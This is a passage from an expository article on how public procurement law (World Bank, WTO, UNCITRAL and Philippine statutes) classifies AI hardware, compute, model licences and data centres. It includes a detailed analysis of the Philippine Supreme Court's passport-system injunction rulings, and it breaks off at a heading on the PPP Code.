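# How procurement law classifies AI systems and computing power: goods, services or infrastructure

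## What the procurement categories are and what depends on them

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by governments and other public bodies. UNCITRAL (2011), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, estimates that procurement may account for 10 to 20 percent of a country's GDP and half or more of its government's spending. Because officials make the choices and the public pays, most states regulate these purchases more tightly than private ones. Under a typical procurement law, a ministry has to advertise what it wants, compare offers by criteria it announced beforehand, obtain approval for the contract and give losing firms a way to contest the result.

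Most procurement laws sort purchases into categories and apply different rules to each, for practical reasons. An official can inspect a truck on the day it arrives and send it back. A bridge takes years to build, on ground that nobody fully knows in advance, and advice is hard to judge even after the adviser has given it. UNCITRAL (1994) relied on this kind of reasoning when it extended its model law from goods and construction to services, holding that buying services involves "different considerations".

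Artificial intelligence fits these categories poorly. A government that wants an AI system may need a building full of specialised chips, or computing time on chips that someone else owns. It may also need a licence to use a model, which is the trained software that produces text, code or predictions, and engineers to adapt and run it. Firms sell these separately and in bundles. A ministry can get the same capability by buying servers, paying a monthly bill or entering a thirty-year partnership, and the category depends on the form of the deal.

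### Three sets of categories

The World Bank's *Procurement Regulations for IPF Borrowers* (2025) bind governments that spend the Bank's investment project financing (IPF) loans. They divide purchases into four categories. Goods are commodities, machinery, equipment and the like, together with related services such as installation, training and initial maintenance. Works are construction, repair and demolition, also with related services. Consulting services are those "of an advisory or professional nature". Non-consulting services are all other services, which the Bank expects borrowers to contract by "measurable outputs". Its examples are drilling, aerial photography, satellite imagery and mapping.

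The Bank's definition of goods includes "Plant", meaning equipped facilities that a contractor designs, supplies, installs and commissions. A data centre that a single firm delivers ready to run could count as Plant, and so as goods, even though most of what a visitor sees is a building.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, a treaty under which member governments open their tenders to one another's firms, has only two basic categories, goods and services. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2019) reprints the text. Consulting has no category of its own, and construction counts as a kind of service, one that has as its objective "civil or building works". However, each party lists the goods, services and construction services that it opens to foreign bidders in three separate annexes.

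The UNCITRAL model law, a template that states may copy into their own statutes, has three categories: goods, construction and services. The 1994 version defined goods as objects of every kind, and expressly added electricity. It defined services as anything that was neither goods nor construction. According to a United Nations drafting note, the drafters of the 2011 version moved these definitions out of the law and into its explanatory guide. The 2011 law offers a range of procedures for standard, urgent, low-value and complex purchases, so the nature of a purchase matters more than its category.

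The World Bank therefore classes a contract to build a data centre as works, the model law classes it as construction and the WTO agreement classes it as a service. All three are correct, because each body defined its categories for its own purpose, and a label means little to a reader who does not know which rules apply to it.

### What the label decides

A threshold is the contract value above which the full rules apply. Each party to the WTO agreement sets its own thresholds, and the one for construction is usually far higher. For central ministries in both the European Union and the United States, the threshold is 130,000 special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for goods and services, and 5 million for construction. So a ministry's building contract worth 3 million can fall outside the agreement, while a chip order of the same value would be covered.

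Officials value a lease longer than a year by adding any estimated residual value to the payments over the whole term. If the contract has no end date, they multiply the monthly payment by 48. They would therefore value a ministry's open-ended contract for computing time at 100,000 a month at 4.8 million.

The agreement does not normally apply to buying or renting land and existing buildings, or to procurement "with a view to commercial sale or resale", whatever the size of the purchase. A ministry that leases an empty data hall may therefore have no obligations to foreign bidders, while one that buys hosting in the same hall may have to hold a tender open to them. A state body that buys chips to sell time on them to companies could argue that the agreement does not apply.

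The category also affects whether buyers choose mainly on price or on quality. Traditionally, a buyer of goods or works writes a specification and takes the cheapest offer that meets it, while a buyer of advice ranks firms by quality first. The World Bank still has separate lists of selection methods for goods and works and for consulting. For consulting services, it allows quality-based selection, in which evaluators score the technical proposals without regard to cost and then look only at the best firm's price. It recommends this method for specialised assignments whose terms are hard to define and whose proposals would not be comparable.

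The selection methods for the different categories have become more alike, though. In international tenders that use its standard documents, the Bank now requires "Rated Criteria" (marks for quality) for goods and works as well, except for medicines, vaccines and commodities. For contracts worth US$10 million or more, quality must carry 50 to 80 percent of the score if the procurement risk is high or substantial, and 10 to 40 percent if it is moderate or low. A borrower that buys a large and risky AI system as goods must therefore still give quality at least half the marks.

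The most important distinction in the Bank's system is between consulting and everything else, because of the conflict-of-interest rules. A firm that provided consulting services to prepare or implement a project may not then supply the goods, works or non-consulting services that result from them, and neither may affiliates under common control. A supplier also may not become the consultant on its own supplies. If the advisory arm of a cloud company helps a ministry decide what computing it needs, the company may not then sell it that computing. The bar has one wide exception, for firms that together carry out a turnkey or design-and-build contract. A ministry that buys the design and the system in one package therefore avoids the bar but gives up the independent adviser.

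The classification also affects domestic firms. When a borrower tenders internationally for goods, it may add 15 percent to the price of foreign-made items before comparing offers, which is US$15 million on a US$100 million order of imported servers. For works, the margin is 7.5 percent and applies only in countries below a set income level. Plant gets no preference, so nothing is added for the same servers if the borrower buys them as part of an equipped data centre classed as plant. On large works contracts, bidders must normally spend a minimum share of labour cost on local workers.

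Approval and audit depend less on the category, at least at the Bank, which uses a purchase's risk to decide when to review it. Its staff review high-value and high-risk purchases before the borrower signs and check others afterwards, sometimes through a country's supreme audit institution. National laws often tie oversight more closely to the category, for instance by having a separate committee approve public-private partnerships.

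Losing bidders can sometimes hold up a contract. Under the Bank's rules, a borrower must tell every bidder whom it intends to choose and then wait ten business days before awarding the contract. A losing bidder has three business days to ask for an explanation, which can extend this standstill, and a complaint made during the standstill blocks the award until the borrower has dealt with it. No standstill is required when only one firm bid, when the borrower chose the supplier directly, when it orders under an existing framework agreement, or in an emergency. A borrower may choose a supplier directly when the equipment is proprietary and only one source can supply it, and a government determined to buy one developer's AI model might well try to use this ground.

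The WTO agreement gives suppliers a right to review by an authority independent of the buyer, and at least ten days to prepare a challenge. States must also provide "rapid interim measures", which may suspend the purchase, though states may let the reviewing body weigh the public interest against a suspension. A supplier that wins may get no more than the cost of preparing its tender or its challenge. These rights apply only to covered procurement, so a foreign supplier has none of them under the agreement if the contract falls below its threshold or outside a party's lists.

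Ordinary courts may also be able to issue an injunction, an order to stop or perform an act. Some states restrict that power for infrastructure so that lawsuits do not delay roads and power stations. Philippine law counts only the civil works component of an IT project as infrastructure, and a dispute over passport production came to depend on the meaning of that phrase.

### Contracts that mix categories

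Suppose a ministry wants a data centre with its own AI servers. It expects to pay 30 million for the building, 60 million for the servers and 10 million for five years of operation. No single category covers all three, and procurement law usually deals with this in one of two ways.

The ministry can split the purchase and run three tenders, each under its own rules. Builders then compete with builders and chip suppliers with chip suppliers, which tends to bring in more bidders. But the ministry has to coordinate the contracts, and it is responsible for the delay if the servers arrive before the cooling works. Splitting also invites abuse, because three small contracts may fall below thresholds that one large contract would cross. The WTO agreement forbids buyers to divide a procurement with the intention of escaping the rules, and the World Bank forbids splitting to avoid competition when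 a borrower selects a firm directly.

The other way is to keep one contract and classify all of it by its main part. If the test is value, the contract here is for goods, because the servers are worth more than everything else combined. If the test is purpose, a ministry that mainly wants a national facility is buying works, but one that mainly wants computing power and cares little about the building is not. Lawyers can defend either reading, so the purpose test gives a buyer more freedom to choose which rules apply. The value test is harder to manipulate, but its result can change if chip prices move between the estimate and the tender.

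The 1994 model law classified the most common mixture by value, counting services incidental to a supply of goods as goods if they were worth no more than the goods themselves. It had a parallel rule for construction. The World Bank similarly includes "related services" in its definitions of goods and works, but sets no numerical limit. The WTO agreement covers goods, services "or any combination thereof", so it does not exclude a contract merely for being mixed, although someone still has to decide which threshold applies. European Union law classifies some mixed contracts by their main subject and others by estimated value.

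### Build-operate-transfer and its relatives

In all these cases the state pays a supplier for a thing or a task. In a public-private partnership (PPP), a private firm takes on a public asset or service under a long-term contract, bears significant risk and earns according to performance. Build-operate-transfer (BOT) is one form of PPP. The state grants a firm the right to build a facility, often on public land, and the firm finances and builds it. The firm then operates the facility for a fixed term, commonly decades long, and recovers its costs from users' fees, state payments or both. When the term ends, it transfers the facility to the state, usually for free or for a nominal price.

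Under build-own-operate (BOO), the firm keeps the facility rather than handing it over. Under build-own-operate-transfer (BOOT), the firm holds title during the term and gives it up at the end, whereas under a plain build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract the state may own the facility throughout.

The term "concession" describes how the firm earns its money, though people often use it interchangeably with "BOT". The state gives the firm the right to exploit a work or a service, and the firm earns its income from the proceeds and bears the risk that too few customers come. A BOT toll road is normally a concession too, but a BOT prison that the state pays for at an agreed rate normally is not, because the firm does not bear that risk. The World Bank does not apply the distinction strictly and writes of BOO, BOT and BOOT "concessions or similar types" of arrangement.

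BOT has a large effect on everything described above because most of the category rules do not apply to the private partner's purchases. Once a borrower has selected the partner in a way the Bank accepts, the partner buys the goods, works and services for the facility from eligible sources by its own procedures. A government that obtains an AI data centre this way holds a competition only for the partner, which then orders the chips as any company would, so rival chip makers have no public tender to enter. Foreign firms often have no treaty right to compete for the partnership either. According to a WTO brochure, all parties to the revised agreement fully cover construction services, but only three cover BOT contracts, works concessions or other PPPs.

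### Two letters in a reference number

World Bank-funded tenders show how loosely the category labels fit computing. Each tender's reference comes from the Bank's online tracking system, which the World Bank's *Systematic Tracking of Exchanges in Procurement (STEP)* describes, and two letters in the reference give the category. The Bank's project pages list these codes as GO for goods, CW for civil works, CS for consultants and NC for non-consulting services.

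Network equipment is a plain example of goods. In 2025, Pakistan's tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, issued a *Request for Bids for Procurement of Data Center Network Equipment* with the reference PK-FBR-479827-GO-RFB, in which "GO" stands for goods.

The Competitive and Livable City of Karachi project, also on a Bank loan, used GO, the code for goods, in a tender for co-location and cloud hosting. Co-location means renting space, power and cooling for one's own servers in another firm's data centre; with cloud hosting the customer rents the servers as well. Under the Bank's definitions one would expect NC, the code for non-consulting services, which the Government of Sindh (2024) used under the same project for a door-to-door survey of property. *Procurement of Data Center Co-location Services* (2026), a later tender from a unit of PPRA, Pakistan's federal procurement regulator,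 classifies co-location as "non-consultancy services". Its notice specifies selection by least cost, but its instructions to bidders give quality 70 percent of the weight, so even the right classification did not settle how the regulator would choose a bidder.

India's Department of Personnel and Training (DoPT) made the opposite choice from Karachi. Its *Request for Bids (RFB) for Selection of Firm for upgradation and operations* (2025) covers a digital learning lab for civil servants in New Delhi. For a lump sum, one firm was to set up virtual- and augmented-reality equipment, develop e-learning content, some of it AI-driven, and provide the staff to run the lab. Equipment is goods, and content development could be classed as professional work, but DoPT classed the whole contract as non-consulting services, and its reference includes the letters NC.

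These choices have limited consequences because the Bank's rules apply the same selection methods, conflict-of-interest bar and standstill to goods and non-consulting services. The clearest difference is the price preference for locally made goods. If DoPT had coded the lab as consulting services (CS), it would have had to use different selection methods, and the winner would have risked exclusion from supplying equipment to the lab later.

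### One AI purchase in six parts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A government that wants to run such a model under its own control, and rent extra capacity when demand is high, has to make at least six purchases. The table sorts them by the World Bank's categories.

| Part of the purchase | Usual category | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power supply | Works | Becomes goods, as Plant, if one contractor delivers the facility equipped and running |
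| Chips and servers | Goods | Little; leased equipment is still equipment |
| Rented computing time | Non-consulting services | Local habit, as in Karachi |
| Model licence | Goods if the buyer receives a copy, non-consulting services if it pays for access | The way the developer delivers the model |
| Custom training | Consulting services | Becomes non-consulting if the buyer can specify a measurable result |
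| Staff who run the system | Non-consulting services | Becomes consulting if they mainly advise |

The first three rows follow fairly directly from the definitions. Power can fall into more than one category, since a substation is works, a generator is goods, and electricity itself counted as goods under the 1994 model law. Rented computing time suits the non-consulting category well because a buyer can measure it in hours of chip use and in the share of time the service is available.

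The model licence is the hardest to classify. The Bank's definition of goods lists physical things and related services, but not software. If the developer hands over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, the ministry can store and run them on its own machines, like other software it has bought. Far more often, a frontier developer keeps the weights and sells access over a network, which looks like a service with measurable output. Two ministries can therefore use the same model under different categories. The distinction matters less under the WTO agreement, which lets buyers shorten the tender period for "commercial goods or services" alike, down to ten days if they publish and accept tenders electronically. In the United States, much more depends on commercial status.

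Custom training means adapting a model to a ministry's own documents or tasks. The two sides may not know at the outset what the model can learn, and the ministry is paying for the engineers' judgement. This suggests treating the work as a consulting service and selecting the supplier by quality. If the ministry can specify a test that the finished model must pass, the output is measurable and the ministry may treat the work as non-consulting. Under the WTO agreement, a buyer may also approach a supplier of its choice for a prototype, or for a first good or service developed at its request under a research contract, but not for later production in quantity.

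The category chosen for the training also affects the rest of the purchase. If a ministry hires a frontier developer as a consultant to adapt a model and plan the system around it, the conflict-of-interest bar may prevent that developer from selling the licence and computing time that follow. Buying everything in one turnkey contract removes the bar but ties the ministry to a single supplier for the building, the chips and the model.

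Staff are easier to classify. Technicians who keep the machines running provide a routine service, and people who advise officials on how to use the model provide a consulting service. If the state employs the same people directly, procurement law no longer covers their work, because the WTO agreement excludes public employment contracts.

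## The Philippine passport dispute over what counts as infrastructure

In September 2010 the Supreme Court of the Philippines had to decide whether a computer system for producing passports was infrastructure. A trial judge had issued an injunction against the system, and Philippine trial courts may not issue injunctions against the government's infrastructure projects. In *Department of Foreign Affairs v. Falcon*, Justice Leonardo-De Castro (2010), writing for a unanimous division of five, remarked that the Court had never faced this question about an information technology (IT) project. The government won the case but lost on this question, and it later asked the Court to change its reasoning.

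### From a BOT contract to a public purchase

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, had given its member states until April 2010 to issue machine-readable passports. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs (DFA) chose to meet the deadline through a build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract and obtained the President's approval. It opened the bidding in January 2000. Several firms took part, but the bids committee found that only BCA International Corporation's bid met the requirements, so the department negotiated with BCA alone. They signed a contract in February 2001 and an amended one in April 2002. Punay's newspaper report on the judgment, *Supreme Court upholds termination of P2-billion DFA machine contract*, puts the contract's value at 2 billion pesos.

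Besides printing, BCA had to finance and develop the system, prepare the sites, scan old application records into databases, train the ministry's staff and supply consumables, including printer supplies. After a planning phase, BCA would install the system at a central facility, then at ten regional consular offices and finally at eighty posts abroad. It would run the system for the contract term and then hand over the hardware, the software and the source code or licences at its own expense.

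The project stalled after the planning phase, and each side blamed the other. BCA complained that the ministry had taken almost three years to accept its plans, because every new foreign secretary wanted to review the award, and that the ministry would not approve a site for the central facility. The ministry said that BCA's documents were deficient, that its proposed site was insecure and that it might not have the money to finish. In February 2005 the ministry demanded proof of capital, including a bank guarantee for a credit facility of 700 million pesos. BCA replied that the ministry had checked its finances before the tender and that the contract required nothing more.

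The ministry terminated the contract on 9 December 2005. BCA declared the ministry in default two weeks later, and in April 2006 it asked the Philippine Dispute Resolution Center, a private arbitration body, to hear the dispute. The ministry refused to appear. The arbitration clause named a set of rules but no institution, and two of BCA's lawyers were on the centre's list of arbitrators.

Meanwhile the ministry arranged for the central bank, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, to provide its passports. The bank invited bids for a system to produce electronic passports, which carry a chip. BCA feared that a new supplier would start work before any arbitrator had considered its claim, so it asked the regional trial court in Pasig City to preserve the status quo.

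Judge Franco Falcon issued a temporary restraining order on 23 January 2007. On 14 February he granted a preliminary injunction, on condition that BCA post a bond of 10 million pesos. The injunction barred the ministry and the bank from awarding a contract for "any similar electronic passport or visa project", or carrying out one they had already awarded. The ministry and the bank went directly to the Supreme Court on 2 March, and the Court suspended the injunction ten days later. In July 2008 the bank awarded the contract to a foreign supplier, Francois Charles Oberthur Fiduciaire. The purchase was well under way when the Court gave judgment in 2010, but the Court still had to rule on whether Falcon had the power to stop it.

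### Three statutes, two meanings of infrastructure

The government relied mainly on *Republic Act No. 8975*, which the Philippine Congress passed in November 2000 to keep lawsuits from delaying public works. Under section 3, only the Supreme Court may issue a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction to stop certain acts on a "national government project". These include acquiring the site, bidding or awarding the contract, carrying it out, and terminating or rescinding it. An order that breaches this rule is void, and the judge who issued it faces at least sixty days' suspension without pay. The one exception is for matters of extreme urgency that involve a constitutional issue.

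The ban covers only provisional orders. After a full hearing, a trial court may still find an award void and order a new tender, or give the contract to the bidder who should have won. A losing bidder on a road contract can therefore still sue, but the road may be built before it wins.

Section 2 defines national government projects as three groups: national "infrastructure, engineering works and service contracts"; all projects under the BOT Law; and "other related and necessary activities", such as supplying and installing equipment, "regardless of the source of funding". Congress did not define the word infrastructure, so the lawyers had to look for a definition in other statutes.

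The Philippine Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) Law, as Congress amended it in 1994 through *Republic Act No. 7718*, lists the kinds of public facility that private firms may finance and build, including highways, power plants, slaughterhouses and "information technology networks and database infrastructure". Agencies may add to the list. The law suits projects that consist mostly of machines because it counts the supply of equipment and services as part of construction, and it covers cases in which an equipment supplier operates the facility and trains Filipinos to run it. The implementing rules normally required a project to recover at least half its cost, which a passport system can do because applicants pay fees.

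The other definition is in *Republic Act No. 9184*, the Philippine procurement act of 2003, which governed purchases made with public money. The act divides purchases into goods, infrastructure projects and consulting services. Infrastructure projects cover building and repair work on roads, ports, schools and the like, including the "civil works components of information technology projects". Goods cover equipment, supplies and routine services such as maintenance, trucking and security, which the World Bank would class as non-consulting services. In a publicly funded passport system, then, the computers, the printers and their upkeep are goods, and only work such as fitting out a building is infrastructure.

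### Why the e-passport system was goods

The government told the trial court that the e-passport system was a BOT project. Falcon assumed it was and accepted BCA's argument that the BOT Law's entry for information technology had to be read together with the procurement act. On that reading, only the civil works in a BOT project were immune from injunctions. He concluded that he could halt the tender for a passport production system because it appeared to go beyond civil works.

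The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. Congress had introduced the procurement act's definitions with "For purposes of this Act", and a definition written for one statute does not settle what the same word means in another. Leonardo-De Castro saw even less reason to apply the act's definition to the BOT Law, which was older and already had its own list of projects. The procurement act's implementing rules supported this reading, because they excluded BOT projects except for any portion that the government financed.

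The whole IT system in a BOT project is therefore infrastructure, including its software and databases. BCA's contract, for example, combined site preparation with databases, training and consumables. If the e-passport system had also been a BOT project, the government would have been right that Falcon had no power to enjoin it.

However, the evidence showed it was an ordinary purchase. The central bank's invitation to bid cited a procedure from the procurement act's rules. An assistant secretary of the ministry admitted in the trial court that the bank would pay the suppliers, and the notice of award included a warning of penalties under the same rules. Before the Supreme Court, the government stopped calling the system a BOT project and argued only that it was a national government project of some kind.

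Under the procurement act, only civil works could count as infrastructure, and the government had not shown that the purchase included any. It called no witnesses at the injunction hearings and submitted no evidence about the details of the system. Calling the purchase a "service contract" or a "related and necessary" activity would not have helped, because the government would still have had to prove a link to infrastructure. Congress had defined service contracts as "infrastructure contracts" for services, and the Court took related activities to mean activities related to infrastructure, engineering works, service contracts or BOT projects.

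The Court therefore classed the e-passport system as goods. It found support for this in the invitation to bid, where the bank had cited a procedure that applied only to goods. An agency that has run a goods tender will find it hard to persuade a judge later that it was building infrastructure.

Because the ban on injunctions did not apply, Falcon's power came from the Alternative Dispute Resolution Act of 2004, which allows a regional trial court to protect a party to an arbitration before the arbitrators have taken office. The Court treated the act as a general law that gives way to the ban wherever the ban applies. Punay reported that the Court had placed the e-passport project under the BOT Law, but the Court held that the project fell outside it.

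The lack of evidence makes the ruling narrower than it looks. If the central bank had been building a printing plant to house the system, the plant would have been infrastructure, and the government could have argued that the machines inside it were "related and necessary", since Congress had named the supply and installation of equipment as an example. The Court required only that an activity be "necessarily related" to an infrastructure project, and did not say how close the relation must be. A data centre would raise this question because data halls are built to house servers.

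### Why the injunction still fell

Even when a Philippine court has the power to issue an injunction, the applicant must show a clear right and an urgent need to prevent harm that money cannot repair. Harm counts as irreparable when there is no standard for measuring it with reasonable accuracy.

The Court said little about BCA's right. The ministry argued that the two projects differed because BCA's passports would have used a printed optical code that the new chips had made obsolete. BCA answered that its contract also provided for chips. The Court left that dispute to the arbitrators and based its ruling on the question of harm.

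If the government ends a project through no fault of the firm, or if both sides agree to end it, section 7 of the BOT Law entitles the firm to its actual expenses plus a reasonable rate of return, up to the rate in the contract. Congress also required insurance to cover the government's interest in such cases.

The contract with BCA had more detailed formulas. If the ministry defaulted before the system was complete, it had to take over the facility with its debts and pay BCA's certified costs, less those debts, plus 10 percent. For example, if BCA had spent 300 million pesos and left no debts, it would receive 330 million. If the ministry defaulted after completion, it owed a much larger sum, the present value of the net income BCA could expect over the rest of the term. If BCA defaulted, it owed the ministry damages equal to its performance security, and its lenders could foreclose on the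 facility or propose a replacement operator.

Whichever side was at fault, the law or the contract provided a way to calculate the loss. In its request for arbitration, BCA had itself "reasonably estimated" its damages at 50 million pesos. The Court thought this decisive, because a firm that can estimate its damages can wait to be compensated. The BOT Law promised BCA compensation but did not guarantee that it would get its contract back.

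BCA tried to get around this by amending its petition two days after the injunction order to add a constitutional claim, that a new passport contract would deprive it of property without due process. The Court replied that the dispute was over a contract, so its terms and the applicable statutes determined what process BCA was due. BCA also pointed out that the ministry had set aside no money to pay damages. Leonardo-De Castro answered that the ministry had no duty to reserve funds before a final judgment, since BCA might turn out to be the party that owed money.

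BCA later objected that the judgment contradicted itself. The government had challenged the injunction by certiorari, a remedy against courts that exceed their powers, yet the Supreme Court of the Philippines had found that Falcon had the power to issue the injunction. The court replied in its 2014 resolution in *Department of Foreign Affairs v. Falcon* that certiorari is also available when a court with jurisdiction gravely abuses its discretion. It had said so before about judges who granted injunctions without proof of irreparable harm or to protect a disputed right, and BCA's case had both defects.

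### Why no trial court could have saved the BOT contract

The Court then raised a point that neither side had argued. BCA had asked Falcon to stop the new purchase, but an injunction would in practice have kept BCA's old contract in force until the arbitration ended. The old contract was a BOT project and therefore a national government project, and section 3(d) of Republic Act 8975 forbids trial courts to restrain the "termination or rescission" of such a project. BCA had not expressly asked for that, so the Court found no direct breach of the ban, but it held that an injunction would have violated the act indirectly.

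Leonardo-De Castro explained the purpose of section 3(d) using the ministry's own situation. If a contractor that the government believes to be in default could halt its termination by suing, the government could not hire a replacement until the lawsuit ended, and the public would go without the service. If the contractor turns out to be blameless, it receives compensation under the BOT Law instead of the injunction that other litigants might have obtained.

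Strictly, this point could have decided the case without any discussion of goods. If an injunction against the new system was in substance an injunction against terminating the old contract, the ban applied whatever the new system was. The ruling that the e-passport system was goods matters more to other plaintiffs, such as a bidder that lost the central bank's tender. That bidder would have had no BOT contract to protect and could have asked a trial court to halt the award on ordinary grounds.

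The ruling also has a disadvantage for firms that finance public IT systems themselves. BOT status protects a project from trial courts while the government supports it, but it also means that a firm can't turn to a trial court when the government wants to end the project, and compensation is the firm's remaining safeguard.

### How well compensation worked for BCA

*Department of Foreign Affairs v. BCA International Corporation* (Justice Peralta, 2017) recounts part of the dispute's later history, which tests that safeguard. The private arbitration centre had dismissed BCA's request because the parties had never agreed to use it. A separate tribunal took office on 29 June 2009, three and a half years after the termination. Oddly, the 2010 judgment still urged the parties to agree on a tribunal.

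BCA changed its claim repeatedly. In August 2009 it asked for 100 million pesos, twice its first estimate. In October 2013 it added an alternative claim for about 1.65 billion pesos, the net income it would have earned under the contract, but withdrew the amendment after the ministry objected. In 2015 it asked for 390 million pesos in actual damages and 10 million in other damages. The tribunal admitted this version, and the ministry challenged that decision. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in July 2017 because the ministry could not bring an arbitrators' interim order straight to it. More than eleven years after the termination, the arbitrators had not made an award.

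Estimates of the loss range from 50 million to 1.65 billion pesos, but they measure different things. The largest is expected income, which the contract awards only if the ministry defaults after completion. By its own account, BCA had never been able to start on the central facility, so if the ministry was at fault, the formula that applied was probably costs plus 10 percent. An auditor can calculate that sum with reasonable accuracy from a firm's books.

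The delay is a better objection to the Court's reasoning. A firm that has borrowed to build a public system has to repay its lenders while it waits, and the contract's definition of certified costs left out interest. BCA also wanted more than money, and in every version of its claim it asked the tribunal to order the ministry to approve its site and continue the project. In 2014 the Court told BCA that the judgment did not rule this out, but the remedy became less useful every year because another supplier was producing the country's passports.

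Even so, the Court was probably right to make BCA wait rather than passport holders. If the injunction had lasted until the arbitrators decided, the Philippines would not have had the new system by its April 2010 deadline and would still have been waiting for it in 2017.

### The argument that all public IT is infrastructure

The government had got everything it needed from the 2010 judgment, but it still asked the Court to modify the part about goods, because that part exposed all IT bought with public money to injunctions from trial courts. It argued that a modern state runs on its databases and networks, so infrastructure must mean whatever gives an organisation its support, framework or structure. It asked the Court to read Republic Act 8975 as "reasonably comprehensive" and to apply the Act's ban on such injunctions to every government IT project, whoever paid for it. It added that the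 civil works rule in the procurement act was a definition for that act alone.

This argument has considerable merit. The ban applies "regardless of the source of funding", which is hard to reconcile with a ruling that makes the outcome depend on funding. BCA's passport system counted as infrastructure because BCA was to finance it, while the central bank's system, which did the same job for the same ministry, counted as goods because the bank paid for it. An injunction against the central bank's system would harm the public at least as much as one against BCA's.

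The Senate's debates also gave the government some support. The act replaced an older decree that listed the protected projects. Senator Cayetano explained that the new bill had no such list because nobody could know what might count as infrastructure in ten or twenty years. He also feared that "a brilliant lawyer" would treat any omission as permission to seek an injunction. Six years after the act passed, BCA's lawyers made a similar argument about passports.

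The Court denied the government's motion in November 2014. It saw "practical wisdom" in protecting all IT projects equally, but held that the government should take this to the legislature. Republic Act 8975 does not define infrastructure, so the Court took the definition from the law that governs the project, which is the BOT Law for private money and the procurement act for public money. The procurement act plainly counts only the civil works of an IT project as infrastructure, and courts may not extend a statute to cases Congress left out, even if the omission was careless.

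This reply does not fully answer the government's point about the definition. In 2010 the Court refused to apply the procurement act's definition to the BOT Law, partly because Congress had written it years later and for the procurement act only. Both reasons apply equally to Republic Act 8975, which is also an older, separate act. Unlike the BOT Law, Republic Act 8975 had no definition of its own, which justifies looking elsewhere for a meaning but does not show why the Court should choose the narrower one. The Court presumed that Congress had known of the earlier laws in 2003 and had treated public and private IT projects differently for "a valid legislative purpose", but it never identified that purpose.

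Section 58 of the procurement act supports a better argument, which the Court did not use. It gives regional trial courts jurisdiction over agencies' final decisions on bid protests, subject to any law that gives the Supreme Court sole power to issue injunctions on "Infrastructure Projects of Government". Under the same act, only the civil works of an IT project count as infrastructure projects. Congress therefore used the narrow term when it set the boundary between the two courts for public purchases. This suggests that Congress in 2003 understood the ban not to cover computers and software, although the section does not change the ban itself.

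The functional argument also has no natural limit. Payroll software gives an organisation support and structure, but so do its telephones, its office computers and the firm that repairs them. If all of these were infrastructure, trial courts could halt very few purchases, and little would remain of the review that section 58 gives them. A protest to the agency does not pause the bidding, and although the agency must resolve the protest before it awards the contract, it is judging its own decision. Bidders whose protests fail would lose their main way to stop an unlawful award before the supplier delivers, which is a trial court's order. It would also be harsh to extend a ban that can cost a judge two months' pay.

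The distinction may reflect a concern about construction costs. In the opening section of Republic Act 8975, Congress declared that it wanted to avoid unnecessary increases in "construction, maintenance and/or repair costs". An injunction against a half-built bridge leaves crews idle and concrete exposed to the weather, while an injunction against an equipment tender causes delay but usually leaves nothing half-built. This might explain why Congress protected the civil works of an IT project and left the rest to the ordinary rules, but it does not explain why the same equipment gains protection when a private firm finances it.

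The passport case is only weak evidence of the harm the government feared, since the Supreme Court suspended Falcon's injunction within ten days of the government's petition and the bank awarded its contract well before the international deadline. But the Court discourages parties from skipping the lower courts, and it took this petition directly because the question was new and important. An agency making a routine software purchase could not count on the same speed.

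The Court's reading fit the statutory text better, and the government's objection was really to the policy. Under that reading, an agency could change its exposure to injunctions by changing who paid. Under the statutes the Court was applying, any regional trial court with jurisdiction over the dispute could have enjoined a ministry that bought AI servers from its own budget. If a private partner had supplied the same servers under a BOT contract, only the Supreme Court could normally have stopped the project. Congress has since had two chances to remove this difference, when it replaced the BOT Law with a PPP Code in 2023 and the procurement act with a new one in 2024.

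## Current Philippine law applied to an AI data centre

The Congress of the Philippines removed most of this difference when it replaced the procurement act with *Republic Act No. 12009* (2024), which extended the ban on injunctions to everything the government buys. Under section 87, only the Supreme Court may issue a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction against a public purchase of goods, infrastructure projects or consulting services. The ban applies from the tender to the performance and termination of the contract. If the central bank bought its e-passport system today, a trial judge could not suspend the purchase, even though the system would still be goods.

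The category of a purchase therefore no longer determines which court may halt it, but it does determine who may still bid, how the agency chooses a winner and what licences the winner needs.

### What the new procurement act kept

The definitions hardly changed. Infrastructure projects still include only the "civil works components of information technology projects", and goods still include contracted services. The Government of the Philippines clarified both points in *The Implementing Rules and Regulations of Republic Act No. 12009* (2025). The rules use "infrastructure projects", "civil works" and "works" interchangeably, so only the building work in an IT project counts as infrastructure. They also count "all types of services" as goods, except consulting and infrastructure. The Act itself lists repair, trucking, cleaning, security and "analogous" services, so under its wording an agency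 might have had to argue that cloud computing is analogous to the listed services.

The rules adopt the purpose test for mixed contracts. A project's "primary purpose" decides whether the whole project is goods, infrastructure or consulting, and the agency then sets separate requirements for each component. An equipped data centre is therefore goods if the agency mainly wants computing power and infrastructure if it mainly wants a permanent facility, whatever each part costs.

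### Challenging a purchase without an injunction

A losing bidder now depends on the protest procedure. Under the Government's rules, it has three calendar days to ask the bids and awards committee, the officials who run the tender, to reconsider. The committee has seven days to answer. The bidder then has seven days to protest to the head of the agency and must pay a non-refundable fee, which the Act caps at 5 million pesos. It may go to a regional trial court only after completing these steps, and the court must dismiss a suit that skips them.

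The Act does not make clear whether a bidder can block the award of a large contract by appealing. For contracts above an amount that Congress left the rules to set, the agency head's decision on a protest becomes final after ten days unless the bidder appeals to the trial court. The agency must also resolve protests before it awards the contract. A bidder could argue that its appeal keeps the protest unresolved and so blocks the award, which would give it much of what an injunction used to give. The agency would reply that a protest ends when the agency head decides it. The agency probably has the better argument, because the rules require officials to resolve doubts "in favor of government procurement", and Congress is unlikely to have stopped judges from suspending an award while letting a bidder suspend it by filing an appeal.

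Republic Act 8975, the 2000 statute at the centre of the passport case, appears to remain in force. Neither of the new repeal clauses names it, and its ban on injunctions is consistent with the new bans. It suspends judges who enjoin a national agency's building contract and voids their orders. Republic Act 12009 has no such penalty for a judge who enjoins a purchase of servers and no clause that voids the order, although the Supreme Court could still set it aside. A judge therefore still takes a greater personal risk by enjoining civil works than by enjoining an equipment purchase.

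### The PPP Code

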